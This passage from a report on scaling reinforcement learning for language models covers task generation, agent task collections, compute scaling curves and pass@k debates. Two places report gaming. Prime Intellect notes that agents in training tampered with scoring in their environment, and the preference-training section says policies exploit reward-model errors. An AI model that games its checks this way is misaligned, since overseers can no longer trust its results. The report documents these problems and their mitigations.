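GPT-5 first extracts a useful passage from each messy web page. The researchers later drop any question that the policy answers correctly in all 16 attempts.

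With three options, the policy could usually eliminate the wrong ones without doing the reasoning, but with nine it gave mixed results on more than 70% of the mathematics questions. When it had no options and had to write the missing steps itself, it failed every time on over 83% of them, largely because it ignored the gap and solved the whole problem from the beginning.

Mixed results don't guarantee a useful question, however. A policy that guessed at random among nine options would also get mixed results in 16 attempts about 85% of the time. The better evidence is what happened in training. Lu and colleagues built about 700,000 tasks in mathematics, programming and science, and added them to the data of the Qwen model that had stopped improving:

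| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 68.2 | 42.6 | 60.3 |
| After 333 steps on the ProRL tasks | 71.7 | 53.5 | 64.4 |
| 156 more steps on the same tasks | 70.4 | 53.9 | 62.9 |
| 270 more steps with the new tasks added | 73.8 | 55.7 | 66.8 |

The last two runs differ in length as well as in data, but the first of the two was already getting worse at mathematics and science. Most of the tests aren't multiple-choice, so the model had learned more than how to pick options.

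The method also works in fields that had no RLVR data. Training for 100 steps on a set of 180,000 cybersecurity questions made from web pages raised the same Qwen model's average on three tests from 74.6 to 79.0. Most of that gain came from a single multiple-choice test, where practice with the format may have helped.

### Growing new problems from unsolved ones

MagicBeanStalk, from October 2026, starts from the problems that filtering discards. A model may fail a hard problem because it lacks one of several skills that the problem combines. MagicBeanStalk tested this idea on 98 problems that gpt-oss-120b had never solved. Each prompt included a simpler problem and its solution as an example, but not the answer to the original problem. The model then solved 78 of the 98 at least once, and its average accuracy rose from 0% to 46.9%.

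The method makes new problems that require the same skills:

1. **Solve.** Teacher models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, attempt a hard problem until one gets the known answer.
2. **Take apart.** A teacher splits the problem into at most three easier ones, then splits those in turn, up to three levels deep. A split survives only if seeing the easier problems with their solutions helps some model solve the harder one.
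3. **Rebuild.** A teacher writes harder versions of the smallest problems and combines them, level by level, into a new problem with the same structure as the original.
4. **Filter.** The researchers keep a new problem if the policy solves it in one to seven of eight attempts, with at least one correct response that finishes within the length limit.

Asking a teacher directly for variations on the hard problem is much simpler, but it often gives the same problem with a few details changed. Direct requests produced at least one usable new problem for 43.8% of about 1,250 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed in all eight attempts. MagicBeanStalk did so for 74.7%.

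Training on the new problems raised gpt-oss-120b's average on the eight tests from 61.2 to 69.8. Filtered problems from the original collection raised it to 67.0, direct variations to 66.8, and the Golden Goose tasks to 63.1, though the researchers hadn't filtered those tasks to suit the model. The same new problems raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's average from 72.4 to 77.9. That result comes from one attempt per question, and five more correct answers on AIME 2024 account for about two points of the gain.

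All these scores come from responses of at most 16,000 tokens, the same limit as in training. When Lu and colleagues gave the gpt-oss models more room, most of the advantage disappeared:

| Training | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 24,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 61.3 | 72.5 | 75.9 |
| Filtered original problems | 54.0 | 67.1 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Direct variations | 54.2 | 66.4 | 72.5 | 75.6 |
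| MagicBeanStalk | 58.3 | 69.6 | 73.5 | 77.4 |

The untrained model could solve many of the same questions when allowed more tokens, so much of the gain at 16,000 tokens must have come from learning to finish sooner. The method looks better on harder questions. On 47 difficult competition problems, the MagicBeanStalk model scored 27.1 with 32,000 tokens, compared with 16.2 for the untrained model.

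The researchers also used the method in finance, where expert questions are expensive. Starting from 340 questions about corporate credit agreements, they produced more than 14,000 training problems. A small Qwen model trained on these improved from 32.4 to 39.3 on one financial test and from 65.9 to 68.3 on another.

Generated problems can have wrong answers. Three leading models checked 150 of the mathematics problems, and all three rejected the stored answer for 8% of them. The method also needs a teacher that can solve problems the policy can't, and a developer whose model is the strongest may not have one. Training on tasks that the policy invents removes the need for a teacher, but requires some other way of checking the answers.

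### Collecting tasks for agents

Agents need a working environment as well as a question, so their tasks take more work to make. Making more of them still seems worthwhile. Wang and colleagues, whose computer tasks came with generated checkers, trained copies of the same model on 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks. Copies trained on more tasks scored higher throughout training, and the largest run showed no sign of levelling off. They also cite two software engineering projects, SWE-smith and SWE-Gym, that reported log-linear growth up to tens of thousands of tasks, meaning that each doubling of the number of tasks added about the same number of points.

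Wang and colleagues also claim that a greater variety of environments brings gains that more data alone can't, but their evidence for this is weaker. They tested it by having a model imitate successful demonstrations, because running reinforcement learning for every combination would have taken too many resources. Spreading 3,000 demonstrations over 80 environments instead of 10 helped a little, and doubling the demonstrations in the 80 environments helped considerably more. They didn't try 6,000 demonstrations in 10 environments, which would have tested whether more data alone could bring the same gains.

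In July 2026, the company Prime Intellect released more than 365,000 agent tasks. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* lists about 198,000 tasks in software engineering, 137,600 in web research and 28,600 in command-line use. The company gathered them from 23 existing collections, each with its own software and scoring scripts, and adapted them so that developers can run them all through a single interface.

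Many of the tasks turned out to be broken. A sound software task should fail if the agent changes nothing and pass once someone applies the known fix, so the company ran both tests. These are the results for four collections:

| Collection | Tasks before checking | Tasks kept |
|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 |
| Multi-SWE (training set) | 4,703 | 2,232 |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 |

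The headline total still includes all 32,079 tasks from SWE-rebench V2, along with several test sets that developers would normally keep out of training. So well under 365,000 tasks are ready for use.

Tasks that pass both tests can still give wrong scores. Programmers often write tests around one particular fix, checking for the exact wording of an error message or the name of an internal function. An agent that fixes the bug in another way fails such a test, but the known fix passes, so running it doesn't reveal the fault. Prime Intellect has also seen agents in its training runs find ways to tamper with the scoring, which happens in the same environment where the agent works. It now hides the test files until the agent has finished, and plans to move scoring to a separate environment.

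### Predicting what more compute will buy

A developer about to spend millions of GPU-hours would like to know the result beforehand. For pretraining, researchers can extrapolate from small runs with some confidence. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a similar rule for reinforcement learning, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of responses that pass:

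$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the compute spent, $R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling the pass rate approaches. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model's pass rate starts at 30%, has a ceiling of 70%, and gets halfway between them after 10,000 GPU-hours, with $B$ equal to 1. The pass rate is then 50% at 10,000 hours, 56.7% at 20,000, 62% at 40,000 and 65.6% at 80,000. Each doubling takes twice as many additional GPU-hours as the last and raises the pass rate by less.

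The formula separates changes that raise the ceiling from changes that only help training reach it faster. The two look the same in a short run. A larger model was the most effective way to raise the curve. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a large mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, overtook an 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute.

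Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate on 1,000 prompts held out from the training data. The curve therefore predicts performance on more problems of the same kind, and it may not hold for other tasks.

The ceiling is also hard to estimate before a run gets close to it. For this reason, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted only the middle of the curve, where the score rises nearly linearly with the logarithm of compute. That fit doesn't show when the gains will end. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) likewise reports long, log-linear improvement from reinforcement learning on a model with a trillion parameters. With log-linear improvement, each further gain of the same size requires multiplying compute by the same factor.

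Recent work emphasizes testing predictions over fitting curves. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tests its laws on runs with 10 to 100 times more compute, and calls reinforcement learning scaling "poorly understood". In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) predicted the later part of training from the early part, and the accuracy of their predictions depended on the training data and the subject of the test.

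### New ability or more frequent success?

More compute would also be worth less if RLVR could only make a model repeat successes it already had. Researchers study this with pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability $p$, the chance is:

$$\mathrm{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A test's score is the average over its problems, and the ranking of two models can change with $k$. Imagine a test of two problems:

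| | Success rate, problem A | Success rate, problem B | pass@1 | pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | Nearly 100% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training nearly tripled the model's score on a single attempt. It also halved the score on 1,024 attempts, because the model lost its rare way of solving problem B.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) found this pattern and concluded that RLVR doesn't extend what a model can do. Later that year, *ProRL* reported that longer training on more varied tasks did let a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, mainly where it had been weak.

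In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues found both results in one set of experiments. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems. Usually, pass@1 went up and pass@1024 went down, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that the Qwen model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data also reversed the direction of the change in the Qwen model's pass@1024 on a programming test.

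Cheng and colleagues collected 16 responses from the Qwen model to each of 240 questions before training and 16 after, then had a language model sort them by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that didn't appear in the 16 original responses to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 original responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's responses used binary search, which is much faster.

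These strategies may not be new to the model. If the original model used a strategy in 1% of its responses, about 85% of 16-response samples would not include it.

Cheng and colleagues explain their results without assuming that the model learns new strategies. In their simplified theory, a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Training removes the strategies that are less useful on the training problems and keeps the rest in the same proportions to one another. Suppose a model uses algebra 50% of the time, exhaustive search 30% and geometry 20%, and training favours the first two. Algebra rises to 62.5%, search rises to 37.5%, and geometry disappears. The model gets better at problems that need search but can no longer solve those that need geometry.

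The same mechanism can raise pass@1024. If training lifts the success rate on a problem from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to nearly 100%. A higher pass@1024 is therefore weak evidence of new ability, since the original model might have solved the same problems with more attempts. A lower score is also inconclusive, particularly when answers can be guessed. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

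The two camps disagree more about what counts as new than about the measurements. Even a user who could generate a thousand responses would need a checker to find the correct one.

### Where preference training stops scaling

Preference training is limited instead by errors in its reward model, which the policy learns to exploit. Prompts are plentiful because the reward model can score a response to almost any request, and it seldom gives two responses exactly the same score.

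*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identifies reward hacking and a loss of variety in the responses as two obstacles to improving preference training with more prompts. Of the three scoring methods it compared, checkers for reasoning tasks resisted hacking best, followed by a reward model given the correct answer, then one given only a good response from an earlier version of the model being trained.

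The researchers also got better results by choosing prompts that were difficult for the model and less open to reward hacking, and by putting mathematics and programming early in training. They suggest that these subjects teach a model to notice small differences between responses. Adding checkers and starting with tasks that suit them are both ideas borrowed from RLVR.

### Transfer to tasks without a checker

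Cheng and colleagues found that training on checkable tasks doesn't reliably improve performance on other tasks, so the shortage of checkers for those other tasks still matters. They trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same mathematics problems, and both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one model's scores rose while the other's fell. Adding programming problems improved programming but not every other skill.

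According to their theory, this happens because training on mathematics strengthens strategies that suit mathematics, and whether that helps another task depends on which strategies the task needs and which the model already tended to use. Imitating worked solutions usually did more harm than reinforcement learning. It lowered the Gemma model's scores on every kind of test outside mathematics, perhaps because the solutions came from a Qwen model that tends to solve problems differently. But the Qwen model did better on graduate-level science questions after imitation than after reinforcement learning.

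Golden Goose also reports transfer to logic puzzles that its new questions didn't cover. The Qwen model's score on these puzzles rose from 80.1 to 81.3 with the new questions, but it rose to 81.1 without them, because the older ProRL tasks already included logic problems.

Puzzles and science questions have definite answers, so results on them show little about how well training carries over to essays or advice. The evidence on such open-ended tasks is mostly discouraging. In Meta's experiments, training a Llama model on mathematics improved its answers to everyday requests much less than training on such requests did. Pyatkin and colleagues found that training on checkable constraints made answers to everyday requests worse, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with rule-based rewards alone, remained a poor general assistant.
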